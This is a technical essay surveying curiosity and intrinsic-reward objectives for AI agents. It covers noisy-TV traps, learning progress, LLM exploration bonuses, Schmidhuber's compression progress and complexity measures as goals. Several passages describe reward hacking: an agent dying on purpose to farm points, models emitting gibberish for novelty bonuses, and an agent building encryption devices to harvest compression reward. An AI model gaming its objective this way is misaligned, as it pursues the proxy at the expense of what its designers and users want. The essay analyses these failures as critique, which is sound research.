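| Error in predicting the next screen | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 0 |
| Error in imitating a random network | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen scored lower than the agent with no curiosity reward. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. The game occasionally repeated the agent's last action at random, so an agent near the boundary could not be sure which room it would be in next. This randomness kept producing prediction errors, and therefore reward, just as a television showing random images would.

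The agent that imitated a random network did much better. Even without the game's points, it regularly found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms, and in one run it found 21. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors, which stand one behind the other, and leave two easier doors shut. Neither the points nor the curiosity reward gave the agent enough reason to save its keys, and it did so only rarely, by luck.

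Once this agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often spent its time near dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, stepped between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are rarer in the agent's experience than safe ones because they are hard to reach. If that is right, rewarding rarity directly caused the attraction to danger. This preference did little harm in a game that could be restarted, but maximising it in a chemical plant would be unsafe.

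### Rewarding progress instead of error

Another remedy for the television is to reward improvement. The idea goes back to Schmidhuber in 1991, but Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no practical way to measure it. In its simplest form, the reward for learning progress is

$$r = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}},$$

the model's error before an update minus its error afterwards.

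Suppose an agent can pull a lever that works a drawbridge, or watch a pixel of static that is black (0) or white (1) at random. Its forward model starts with a squared error of 0.80 on the drawbridge, and each update halves the error. The best prediction for the pixel is grey (0.5), which always gives a squared error of 0.25.

| Updates so far | Error on the drawbridge | Progress on the drawbridge | Error on the static | Progress on the static |
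|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward from the static than from the drawbridge after two updates, and the static keeps giving reward forever. An agent rewarded for progress never gets any from the static, but it gets reward from the drawbridge until it has learned how the drawbridge works.

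Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, made this practical with a second network, which learns how large an error the previous version of the forward model would have made. The reward is

$$r_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\log e_{\text{previous}}\right]-\log e_{\text{current}}.$$

On most kinds of noise, individual errors vary by chance, so the reward fluctuates above and below zero, but it averages zero once the model has nothing left to learn. The logarithm also affects what the agent prefers. It makes cutting the error on the drawbridge from 0.10 to 0.05 as rewarding as cutting it from 0.80 to 0.40, because both halve the error. With plain differences, the cut from 0.80 to 0.40 earns eight times as much reward. The designer's choice of scale therefore determines whether the agent moves on early or stays to perfect what it knows.

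In one test, an agent drove a small car in a valley. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 groups and counted how many the agent visited. In a noisy version, an extra action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers.

| Reward | Groups visited without noise | Groups visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several forward models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
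| Prediction error with the encoder of Pathak and colleagues | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in imitating a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Noise hurt the agent rewarded for learning progress the least, but its lead over the agent rewarded for disagreement is well within the variation between the five runs. Without noise, it explored less than several of the other agents. Imitating a random network did not fully protect against noise either, probably because random numbers keep producing observations that the agent has not seen before.

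The results from Atari games were similar. Hou and colleagues made idle actions show the agent a random photograph, and their agent's score fell by only 3.9% in Space Invaders. The method that did best in the ordinary version of that game lost its entire score. *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026) cites 2026 work by Bhaskara and Wang that also rewards improvement instead of raw error.

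Rewarding an agent for observations it has rarely made does not stop it from watching a television that shows random images. A common count-based bonus is $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ for an observation that the agent has already made $N$ times, so the bonus is 1 for the first sighting and 0.5 for the fourth. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) analyses a small world in which an agent can either inspect something to learn about the world or keep a random display running. The display can produce more distinct observations than an inspection can. The paper proves that if the agent's rewards are counted over at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. More training would not fix this, because the agent is already maximising its reward.

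### Where preferences enter

All of these formulas are value-free because they contain only errors, counts and features. But the designer has to decide what goes into them, as with the state description in empowerment.

Burda and colleagues compared four encoders, looking for features that were compact, kept the important information and stayed stable during training. None of the encoders clearly had all three qualities. Features trained to identify the agent's own actions may leave out important things that the agent can't immediately affect. For example, a hospital robot with such features might learn all about doors and trolleys but never explore the sound of a patient's breathing, because its actions didn't change that sound.

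A designer also decides whether rewards continue after an episode ends, which affects how much risk the agent will take. In their work on random networks, Burda and colleagues imagine Alice, who is trying a difficult jump to reach a secret room in a video game. If a failed jump cut off all future curiosity reward, she would be too cautious to try. They therefore let the curiosity reward continue after a game over, and their agents explored more rooms. They did not do the same for the game's points, because an agent could then collect easy points near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

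What a curious agent does also depends on what its designer counts as new. In novelty search, a method from evolutionary computing, a behaviour scores highly if it is far from the most similar earlier behaviours, and the researcher chooses the measurements that define "far". A robot measured by where it ends up will visit new places, while one measured by the noise it makes may stand still and make new noises. Methods that train an agent to acquire many distinguishable skills involve the same choice. A designer who wants a robot to walk can compare its skills by position alone, which builds in the view that going somewhere matters more than taking up a new pose.

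Designers can even choose whether the same curiosity signal rewards or penalizes unfamiliarity, which can make an agent more adventurous or more conservative. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the error in imitating a fixed network as a penalty. When a system picks the best of several answers from a language model, the penalty lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers, which the system is more likely to score incorrectly.

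Researchers also choose between curiosity rewards by checking which lead to high scores, so human goals influence the reward even if they aren't in the formula. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes earlier work that selected reward functions for evolutionary success across many environments. Its conclusion was that rewards from inside and outside an agent differ only in degree.

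### Asking a language model what is interesting

Rewarding learning progress solves the problem of static, but it also rewards learning things that aren't worth learning. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. The agent can learn each one, so it can keep making progress indefinitely. They argue that hand-written formulas for interestingness consistently fail because an agent that optimises one finds trivial ways to score well.

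The solution was to use a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, including what people say about what interests and bores them. The system first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing. It then gives the language model a description of the environment and a list of tasks the agent already does well, and prompts it to pick out which of the other tasks are interesting. If the model labels a task boring, the system makes that task a thousand times less likely to come up in training.

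The main test was in a version of Crafter without the need to survive. It had 15 tasks that the researchers considered interesting, such as making a pickaxe, and 90 that they considered boring, such as collecting two, three or up to ten pieces of wood. Another 1,023 tasks were impossible for the agent. After 100 million steps, the typical results were:

| How the system chose tasks | Tasks learned, out of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, out of 15 |
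|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 |
| By learning progress and the language model's judgement | 82 | 14 |

The agent with the language model learned more tasks overall, even though it spent less time on the boring ones. In a second environment with 1,364 tasks, nearly all of them too hard, the three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the language model with a perfect record of their own classification and got almost the same results, so the model's classification of what is boring matched theirs. Many people would agree with it, but someone building a house might care a lot about the difference between one piece of wood and ten.

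*OMNI* concedes that a formula for novelty or progress is not enough. It also can't claim to be value-free, since it uses "interesting" to mean roughly new enough and worthwhile to learn. A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a language model write new tasks as code, then checks whether each result is interesting, which again includes whether it is "worthwhile". This brings in the tastes of the people whose writing the model learned from, with less influence from people who write little.

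### Curiosity in the training of language models

Language models now learn to solve mathematical problems partly by trial and error, with a reward for a correct final answer. They often settle too early on a few familiar ways of answering, and several groups have added exploration bonuses to prevent this.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that it finds surprising. For an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens to a question $q$, the bonus is

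$$B(q,o)=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t\mid o_{<t},q),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model itself gave to each token. On its own, this would reward gibberish, which is very surprising. Dai and colleagues therefore cap the bonus at a fraction of the reward for correctness. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1 and the cap is one half, a surprising right answer can earn up to 1.5, and a surprising wrong one never does better than −0.5. Among wrong answers, the confident ones end up with the lowest rewards.

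With a small model, the bonus raised average accuracy on four sets of math problems from 48.2% to 50.6%. On one set of competition problems, the share the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9% to 48.5%. These gains depended on switching the bonus off partway through training. When it stayed at full strength to the end, average accuracy was the same as with no bonus.

Language models have an equivalent of the noisy television. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that if the novelty score depends on surprising words, a model can raise it by producing incoherent text. One response is to measure novelty in something closer to meaning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) compares the model's internal states for different answers and favours answers in directions that the others don't cover. This made the answers more varied and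 raised the chance that at least one of several attempts was right. *ExTra* (2026) gives the novelty bonus only to correct answers, so novel wrong answers get no bonus.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) extends the approach to tasks whose answers no program can check. Its main reward comes from comparing answers in pairs. It adds a diversity bonus and a usefulness bonus, each with a weight of 0.1. The usefulness bonus draws on Schmidhuber's theory of compression. In all these systems, something other than curiosity determines which answers are good, and the curiosity term affects only how widely the model searches for them.

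Whether these bonuses count as curiosity is debatable. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) identifies four components in the older research: a model that predicts the environment, updates to that model during interaction, a reward for the model's improvement, and actions chosen to earn that reward. A bonus for unlikely wording lacks at least the first and third. It makes a language model say unusual things whether or not it learns anything about the world from them.

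### What people do when nobody sets a goal

People explore without being paid for it, and defenders of these rewards sometimes appeal to human play for support, but the evidence so far does not show that curiosity in particular is the reason. Brändle and colleagues (2023) studied adults playing an alchemy game in which players combine elements to make new ones. According to *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), the players seemed to maximise empowerment, preferring actions that would give them more possible actions later.

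Lidayan and colleagues compared people with trained agents in a simplified version of Crafter. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged eight or over play for up to 20 minutes, without telling them about any goal or score. They trained the agents on rewards based on entropy (the variety of situations visited) and on information gain (how unfamiliar the agent's experiences were). The adults explored further than these agents on every measure, although the agents had a million steps of practice and the average adult took only about 2,700 actions. The comparison isn't quite fair to the agents, because the adults already knew what trees and axes are for, and about half of them had played Minecraft, a similar game.

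The researchers then checked which quantities rose with a person's progress. The 2025 preprint reported a link with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. The journal version, *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (2026), instead reports a link with all three among adults, but only a weak link with information gain among children. A player can gain a lot of information, as the study measures it, by trying every button in front of every object, even if most attempts do nothing. Children may do this more because they are worse at guessing what will work.

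The link with empowerment is less impressive than it looks. The study described each situation mainly by what the player was facing and carrying, and added up the empowerment of all the situations in a player's record. Players who collect wood and make tools pass through more such situations, so their total tends to rise as they progress, whatever their reason for playing. Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are sensitive to how they described the situations.

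The researchers also recorded what players said to themselves. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often voiced a goal, such as "I need meat!", reached many more of the game's milestones (a correlation of 0.80). The sample is tiny, and keen players may just talk more about their plans. But a child who needs meat is looking for something specific and will ignore many new things to get it.

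## Compression progress

Schmidhuber's theory of compression progress extends the reward for learning progress to everything the agent has ever observed, and measures the improvement in bits. He uses it to design agents and to explain why people care about science, art, music and jokes.

### Beauty and interest

The agent in this theory stores its whole history of actions, observations and rewards. A compressor, typically a neural network that predicts some parts of the history from others, looks for a shorter description from which the agent could rebuild the whole history. The rules the compressor has found and a list of everything they get wrong both count toward the description's length.

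According to *Driven by Compression Progress*, something is beautiful to an observer who can describe it in few bits, and interesting for as long as that description is getting shorter. A face close to the average of the faces you have seen takes few bits to describe, because you only need to store how it differs from the average. Once you know the face well, it is still beautiful, but it is no longer interesting because your description of it has stopped getting shorter.

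Let $h_{t+1}$ be the history up to time $t+1$, let $p_t$ and $p_{t+1}$ be the compressor before and after its latest round of learning, and let $C(p,h)$ be the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for history $h$. The reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r_{t+1} = C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1}).$$

Suppose an agent watches a lighthouse for 1,000 seconds and writes down a 1 for each second the light is on and a 0 for each second it is off. At first it sees no pattern and stores all 1,000 bits. Then it notices that the light repeats the same sequence every ten seconds. Stating this rule takes 80 bits, and listing four moments when a passing ship hid the light takes another 40. The description is now 120 bits long, so the agent gets a reward of 880, the number of bits saved. If it watches for another 1,000 seconds, it gets no reward, because its old compressor already used the rule.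 It also gets none for listening to 1,000 bits of radio static, because neither its old compressor nor its new one can shorten them.

Both compressors have to describe the same history. If the agent compared the 120 bits it needed before the static with the 1,120 it needed afterwards, it would count the static as a loss of 1,000 bits and learn to avoid new experiences.

An agent rewarded for compression progress has no reason to keep watching a noisy television, or to sit in a dark room where it can predict everything. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) describes an imaginary world of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains static. The agent learns to open the next red box because it can predict that it will learn something there, even though it doesn't know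 what.

Schmidhuber applies the theory to science, music and humour. Under it, Newton's law of gravity is a large discovery because one short formula compresses the records of a great many falling objects. Listeners tire of a song they have just heard ten times, and dislike one that is too strange to follow. On the web page *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber analyses a joke about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The last word breaks the pattern, but readers quickly spot another pattern that explains it, which saves them a few bits.

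Schmidhuber acknowledges that most of this evidence is anecdotal, and he proposes experiments to test whether people's enjoyment peaks when their predictions are improving fastest. Even if the theory is right, it covers only part of what people enjoy, because he leaves out pleasures that come from other sources, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a song that reminds someone of their first kiss.

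### What earns the reward depends on the designer

Compression progress is value-free, but the designer's choice of compressor affects what counts as progress. A compressor that looks only for statistical patterns will never shorten a book of the digits of π, because it can't predict the next digit any better than chance. One that searches for programs might find the short program that prints the digits, which would count as thousands of bits of progress.

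The designer also decides how much computing time a shorter description is worth. One of Schmidhuber's formulas adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, so saving one bit counts as much as halving the running time. Under this formula, a rule that saves 10 bits but takes 1,024 times as long to run brings no reward. If the designer ignored running time, the same rule would bring a reward of 10 bits.

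The data stream matters because every bit saved counts equally, whatever it describes. Suppose a care robot records 10 million bits of video and 100,000 bits of sound per second. If it learns enough about the pattern on the curtains to shorten the video by 2%, it saves 200,000 bits per second. Learning to understand speech could save at most 100,000. If the camera recorded only 50,000 bits per second, the robot could save more by learning to understand speech than by learning about anything it saw.

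Finally, someone has to choose the language in which the compressor writes its descriptions. The invariance theorem, a basic result about Kolmogorov complexity, limits how much this choice can matter. If $K_U(x)$ and $K_V(x)$ are the lengths of the shortest programs that print $x$ in two general-purpose programming languages, then

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV}$$

for every $x$. The constant $c_{UV}$ depends on the two languages but not on $x$. It is roughly the length of a translator, because anyone can convert a program from one language to the other by putting a translator in front of it.

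The constant hardly matters for a long enough record, but an agent has to decide what to do next from a limited history. Suppose one agent's language has a built-in command for musical scales, so that a 1,000-bit recording of a scale takes only 20 bits. A second agent's language has no such command, so it first has to define a scale, which takes 2,000 bits. After one recording, the first agent has earned 980 bits and the second has earned nothing, since the definition is longer than the recording. After three recordings, they have earned 2,940 and 940 bits. After a million, the difference is still only 2,000 bits out of almost a billion, but the second agent may have left after the first recording, having learned nothing from it.

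### The exchange at the Singularity Summit

Schmidhuber presented the theory on 3 October 2009 at the Singularity Summit in New York, a conference on the future of AI. In a 2016 talk, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in abridged form as *AI Alignment*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this presentation to show how hard it is to foresee what an objective rewards. By his account, Schmidhuber proposed "increasing the compression of environmental data" as the one true goal for an AI, and argued that it would lead the AI to do science and create art. Yudkowsky recalls replying that the goal would be best served by something that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

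A live report by The New Atlantis (2009) describes a talk by Schmidhuber about human curiosity and art. He talked about a robot bored in a dark room and caricatures that capture a famous face in a few lines. The blogger objected that people admire a Jackson Pollock painting itself, not any simple equations behind it. The report includes neither a proposed goal for AI nor a question from Yudkowsky, but it is short and could easily have left out both.

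Schmidhuber's papers from the time treat curiosity mainly as an aid to other goals. In a later interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he predicted that users would give AIs many different goals. On which values are good, he said that "the survivors will define this in hindsight". He doesn't seem to have believed he had found the one true goal, so the phrase is probably Yudkowsky's summary. The objection matters whether or not Schmidhuber made the proposal, because it applies to any AI that maximises compression progress.

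### A million bits and a key

Suppose a device picks a random 256-bit key, uses it to encrypt a million ones, and shows the result to the agent. Without the key, the bits look random, so the agent stores all of them. The device then reveals the key and a 5,000-bit decryption program. If describing "a million ones" takes 40 bits, the agent's description of everything the device has shown it shrinks from 1,005,256 bits to 5,296. The agent's reward is 999,960 bits, over a thousand times its reward from the lighthouse. The device can then repeat the process with a new key.

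Adding up the rewards over the agent's lifetime shows why this is so effective. New data lengthen the description when they arrive, and progress shortens it. If the agent starts with an empty history and doesn't discount later rewards, then

$$\text{total reward} = \text{bits added by new data on arrival} - \text{length of the final description}.$$

The most rewarding data therefore look completely random at first and later turn out to be very simple. Such data are rare in nature, but encryption can produce them at any time. Falling apples are much less rewarding once the agent knows the law of gravity, because it can already predict most of what the next apple will do, so it can compress the data only a little further.

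The formula also limits the reward per bit that the agent can get from any source. A sensible compressor never uses much more than one bit to store each bit it observes, because it can always store the data unchanged, so the total reward can't be much greater than the number of bits observed. In each round after the first, the device shows the agent 1,000,256 bits and gives it a reward of 999,960, or 99.97% of that number, so no scientific discovery could give the agent noticeably more reward per bit.

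### Can the theory avoid the device?

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines a similar objection, which Looks credits to Steve Rayhawk. The objection uses a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. A seed of $n$ bits produces a sequence of $2^n$ bits, so a 20-bit seed produces about a million bits. An agent that records the sequence and then sees the seed can replace the record with the seed and the generator.

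Looks points out that the problem disappears if the agent ignores running time and can use almost any program. It can then describe the sequence from the start as the output of a search that tries every seed until one reproduces the first few bits. Learning the seed then saves nothing, because the search would have found it. If each doubling of the running time counts as one extra bit, Looks estimates that learning an $n$-bit seed saves at most about $\log n$ bits. For a 20-bit seed, that is about 4 bits instead of a million.

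But an agent can't check that such a description is correct without running the search. Trying a million seeds is easy, but a 256-bit key has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion per second would need about $10^{59}$ seconds. As Looks notes, compression progress is intended for agents with limited computing power, which can't complete such a search. A faster agent could build a device with a longer key, since each extra bit doubles the number of values to search.

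Producing contrived data would not take too many resources. Schmidhuber does want the agent to take into account the resources its actions use, but this favours the device. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a million bits in about a thousandth of a second, whereas a particle accelerator takes years to build.

The agent might get bored with the device. If its compressor learned the general rule "decrypt each block with the key that follows it", the old compressor could already shorten the next block and key, and the agent would earn nothing. Whether this happens depends on how the designer measures progress. In one of Schmidhuber's versions, the compressor is a program that prints the history so far and stores any later data unchanged. The old program then needs a million bits for each new block, so every new key earns the full reward. With a compressor that learns general rules, the agent would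 have to keep changing the device, for example by using a new cipher or hiding the key. How long that would work depends on the compressor, but the agent would have a strong incentive to keep inventing new versions.

Looks himself suggests weighting the data in advance, so that progress on the knowledge in books or on images of human faces would count but progress on a pseudorandom sequence would not. He calls this "somewhat less elegant, but perhaps more practical". It also brings back the contested choices that the objective was supposed to avoid, since someone has to decide whether scripture deserves more weight than birdsong. Weighting types of data may not solve the problem either. A device could generate thousands of different faces from a secret seed and then reveal the seed, and the resulting progress would count because it would be on images of faces.

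Schmidhuber's framework also lets the designer add an ordinary reward for tasks set from outside. The designer must then decide how many bits a completed task is worth. If helping someone earns 100 points and each saved bit earns 1, one round with the device earns as much as almost 10,000 acts of help.

### Why people stop

Looks also doubts that compression progress fully describes what people find rewarding, because people are inconsistently impatient. In Looks's simple model, a reward $r$ that is $t$ steps away feels worth $r/(1+t)$. Someone who can have 6 units now or 10 one step later compares 6 with 10/2 = 5 and takes the 6. If both rewards are five steps further away, they compare 6/6 = 1 with 10/7 ≈ 1.4 and prefer to wait. So a reader who plans to enjoy a mystery in order may still turn to the last page. Looks suggests that people get the most pleasure from works that keep them from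 using up the rewards too quickly.

A detective novel does resemble the encrypting device, since the reader has to wait for the fact that explains all the others. Readers enjoy this, but they also want food, company and sleep. An agent that wanted nothing but compression progress would stop reading only to find a book that offered more of it.

### The 2026 position paper

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) use compression progress for a more limited purpose, to guide systems that keep improving by training on data or tasks they generate themselves. Such a system must choose what to study before it knows how much it will learn, so a reward it can calculate only afterwards comes too late. They therefore define interestingness as a prediction of future compression progress, based on progress so far.

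To find out when such a prediction is possible, they consider how the shortest available description of an object shrinks as the compressor runs longer. Each breakthrough is a drop in its length. They find that a recent drop is the best sign of another. The expected saving falls exponentially the longer the compressor runs without progress.

The prediction also depends on a prior, an assumption about which objects the system is likely to meet. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three:

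- The Length Prior treats an object as if someone had typed it at random, so it favours short objects.
- The Algorithmic Prior treats it as the output of a randomly typed program. Its formula is $M(x) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|}$, where the sum covers every program $p$ that prints $x$ and $|p|$ is the program's length. It favours objects with short descriptions.
- The Speed Prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

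Suppose 64 bits of an object remain unexplained, and the compressor has made no progress in the last 10 units of effort. The approximate formulas give an expected further saving of $2^{-9}$, or about 0.002 bits, under the Length Prior, $64^2/2^{12} = 1$ bit under the Algorithmic Prior, and zero under the Speed Prior. Two agents with the same evidence could therefore disagree about whether to continue, purely because their designers made different assumptions about the world.

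These units of effort correspond to values of the Busy Beaver function, not to seconds. The function gives the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can run before it stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use this scale to make the results independent of the choice of computer, because they consider no computer the "most basic" one. But they acknowledge that no physical machine could run for that long, and a real agent still has to work with a particular computer and a particular language. A longer version from May, *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026), reports that experiments on three simple computing systems confirmed the theoretical trends.

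They also want to move beyond human judgements of what is interesting, such as those *OMNI* obtained from a language model, because what helps a person learn may not help a machine. This is a plausible point about learning, but in *OMNI* those judgements also kept the agent from spending its time on trivial tasks.

The new definition doesn't clearly rule out the encrypting device either. In the May version, an object is most interesting when it and the agent's earlier experience help to explain each other. A 256-bit key that explains a million stored bits fits this description extremely well. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want the system to judge each object in the context of its whole history, not just its past progress on that object. An agent that had used the device before could therefore learn to wait for the key, even after making no progress on the encrypted block. The position paper warns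 that artificial data may allow a burst of progress followed by none. Its preferred environments, like weather or living things, would keep revealing new regularities at many scales. This counts against any single encrypted block, but less clearly against an endless supply of new ones.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe interestingness as a heuristic for deciding where a system should spend its effort. They don't claim that more compression progress is always good for people. But the systems they hope for would choose their own tasks without human filtering, and would "autonomously seek to discover the richness of the universe they inhabit". If such a system had no other goal, the heuristic would in practice become its goal, and would determine what it did with the resources and people around it.

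## Effective complexity and logical depth as goals

Compression progress rewards an agent for what it learns about the world. A designer could instead reward an agent for the structure of the world it produces, but would need a way to measure structure. Information content, the length of the shortest program that prints a complete description of a thing, is a poor measure because it is highest for noise. Suppose a good compressor stores a novel in 2 bits per character. If a machine replaced each character with a random choice from 32 symbols, the book would need 5 bits per character. An AI that maximised information content would therefore have a reason to replace the text of books with random characters, and one that minimised it would have a reason to erase the text.

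In *Complexity in the Universe*, Bennett considers several other quantities and rejects them. One is free energy, the capacity for irreversible change, which is higher in a vat of nitroglycerine than in a human body. He also rejects the information that distant parts of an object share. Animals have a lot of it, because cells from opposite ends of the body contain the same genome, but breaking a piece of glass also produces a lot of it, because the broken surfaces match atom by atom. An AI that maximized free energy might therefore stockpile explosives, and one that maximized shared information might break glass.

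Information content also doesn't measure how much computation it took to produce something. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that, by the standard measures, a deterministic process can't meaningfully increase information. A short program that simulated all of evolution without random numbers would end with a world full of animals, but the information content of that world would be tiny, because the short program is a complete description of it.

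### Separating regularities from noise

Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity so that it measures only a thing's regularities. Something can have many parts and still have low effective complexity. In a chapter published by the National Academies, Gell-Mann objects to calling something complex merely because it has many similar parts, like the ions in a crystal.

To calculate effective complexity, one has to separate the regularities from the rest. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008), in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*, do this by imagining a scientist who looks for a theory of some data $x$. A theory $\theta$ gives a probability to every possible string of data. It has a length $K(\theta)$, the number of bits needed to state it, and an entropy $H(\theta)$, which measures how much it leaves to chance. A good theory makes $x$ a typical outcome, and its length and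 entropy add up to little more than $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program for the data. The effective complexity is the length of the simplest good theory:

$$\text{EC}(x)=\min_\theta\{K(\theta) : x \text{ is typical of } \theta,\; K(\theta)+H(\theta)\le K(x)+\Delta\}.$$

The number $\Delta$ sets how much longer than $K(x)$ the total may be.

One theory of a record of a million coin tosses is that all strings of a million bits are equally likely. Stating it might take 40 bits, and it leaves a million bits to chance. Another theory specifies the exact record, which takes about a million bits and leaves nothing to chance. The totals are nearly the same, so the record's effective complexity is by definition the length of the simpler theory, about 40 bits. Ay and colleagues prove that, in general, the effective complexity of a random string is roughly the number of bits needed to state its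 length.

### Measuring the work behind an object

Logical depth depends on computing time. The running time of the shortest program would be an unstable measure, because a program only a few bits longer might run much faster. In *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett therefore uses two numbers, calling an object $d$-deep with $s$ bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than $d$ steps is at least $s$ bits longer than it needs to be.

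For example, two kinds of program can print the second million digits of π. One contains the digits, so it runs quickly but is about 3.3 million bits long. The other computes π and throws away the first million digits. It might be only 1,000 bits long, but it takes more time. Anyone who claims the digits came from the fast program has to accept over three million bits of coincidence. Bennett adds that the depth of these digits is unproven, because somebody might still find a short program that prints them quickly.

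Logical depth is different from age. An old rock may contain evidence of a billion years, but a computer could simulate those years quickly because so little happened in them. A fossil is deep because it makes sense only as a product of evolution.

The three measures rank a crystal, a gas and a genome differently:

| Object | Information content | Effective complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
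| Crystal | Low: one small pattern and a rule for repeating it | Low | Low: a short program prints it quickly |
| Gas | Very high: the position and speed of every molecule | Low: a few figures such as temperature and volume | Low: a program can just list the molecules |
| Genome | High, but lower than for a random string of the same length | High, if the right features count as regularities | High: evidence of a long evolution |

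In *Measuring Complexity*, Szabo (1994) similarly compares a hot gas with the DNA of a California condor and concludes that logical depth comes closer to measuring value than a count of bits does.

### Which regularities count?

The genome's effective complexity depends on a judgement about which of its features are regularities and which are noise. Bennett describes part of any genome as "frozen accidents", evolutionary outcomes that could just as well have been different. Someone studying a single condor genome might treat these accidents as noise, but after finding the same ones in all the other condor genomes they compare it with, they might count them as regularities of the species.

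Gell-Mann and Lloyd acknowledge that effective complexity requires distinguishing regularities from features "treated as random or incidental". In Edge's *Plectics*, Gell-Mann says that complexity depends partly on "who or what is doing the describing". The philosopher James McAllister thought that this made effective complexity unsuitable as a measure of information content. He argued in 2003 that the effective complexity of data about the world depends on the investigators' intellectual and practical interests. He also argued that for a string with no physical meaning, it is close to zero, equal to the string's whole Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on how one picks out the regular part.

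Ay and colleagues build this judgement into their mathematics. Their scientist can declare certain properties of the data important and then accept only theories that explain them. For example, a physicist who thinks it important that a certain constant of nature is about 1/137 will tend to find a higher effective complexity in the universe than one who considers the value an accident. Similarly, a publisher may regard the crossings-out in an author's manuscript as noise, while a scholar may find them the most interesting thing on the page. An AI that maximised effective complexity by the publisher's standard would have no reason to preserve the crossings-out.

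One might hope to avoid the judgement by declaring nothing important and letting the formula find the regularities. The main theorem in the paper suggests that this would make the measure almost useless as a goal. It states that, for all but some exceptional strings, an effective complexity above a certain low threshold implies an astronomical logical depth. The threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to state the length of the string's shortest program, plus a fixed overhead. If that program is $n$ bits long, the depth can exceed a tower of powers

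$$n^{n^{n^{\cdots}}}$$

that is $n$ levels high. For $n = 3$ the tower is about 7.6 trillion. For $n = 4$ it already has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The proof uses a theory that fits almost anything, namely that the string is the output of some program of at most $n$ bits that stops within a certain time. This theory is very short, and any string that such a program can print in that time is a typical outcome of it. A human genome takes about 6 billion bits to write down without compression, so stating the length of its shortest program takes a few dozen bits. Evolution had only about four billion years, far too little time to make a depth like the tower's at all likely. With a large enough $\Delta$, the genome's effective complexity is therefore almost certainly a few dozen bits plus the overhead, much like the gas's. The same is true of nearly everything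 else an AI could make, so the AI would have almost nothing to maximise.

Declaring some properties important raises the threshold, and a second version of the theorem shows by how much. For the constraints it covers, and with $\Delta$ increased to match, the increase equals the length of the rule that states the constraint. If a designer needs 10,000 bits to say what matters, the effective complexity of a real object can rise by about 10,000 bits at most. Any large score would therefore come mainly from the designer's list of what is important.

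### An ethic of organised complexity

Logical depth doesn't need such a list, which helps explain why Vidal and Delahaye chose it for their universal ethics. They start from things people already value and want to keep, multiply, share and protect from destruction, such as living beings, books, works of art and scientific theories. They argue that these things are valuable because producing them took a long computation, if one treats the interactions that built them as a computation. In an earlier abstract, they more cautiously call logical depth "certainly a first approximation" of what they are looking for.

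The theory has some attractive consequences. Under Bennett's "slow growth law", a fast process is unlikely to turn shallow objects into deep ones. So a burned library or an extinct species would take a very long time to replace, and an AI that valued depth would have a strong reason to protect them. The AI would also have a reason to preserve evidence of the past, because in Bennett's account a system becomes shallow again once the traces of its history have decayed, however eventful that history was.

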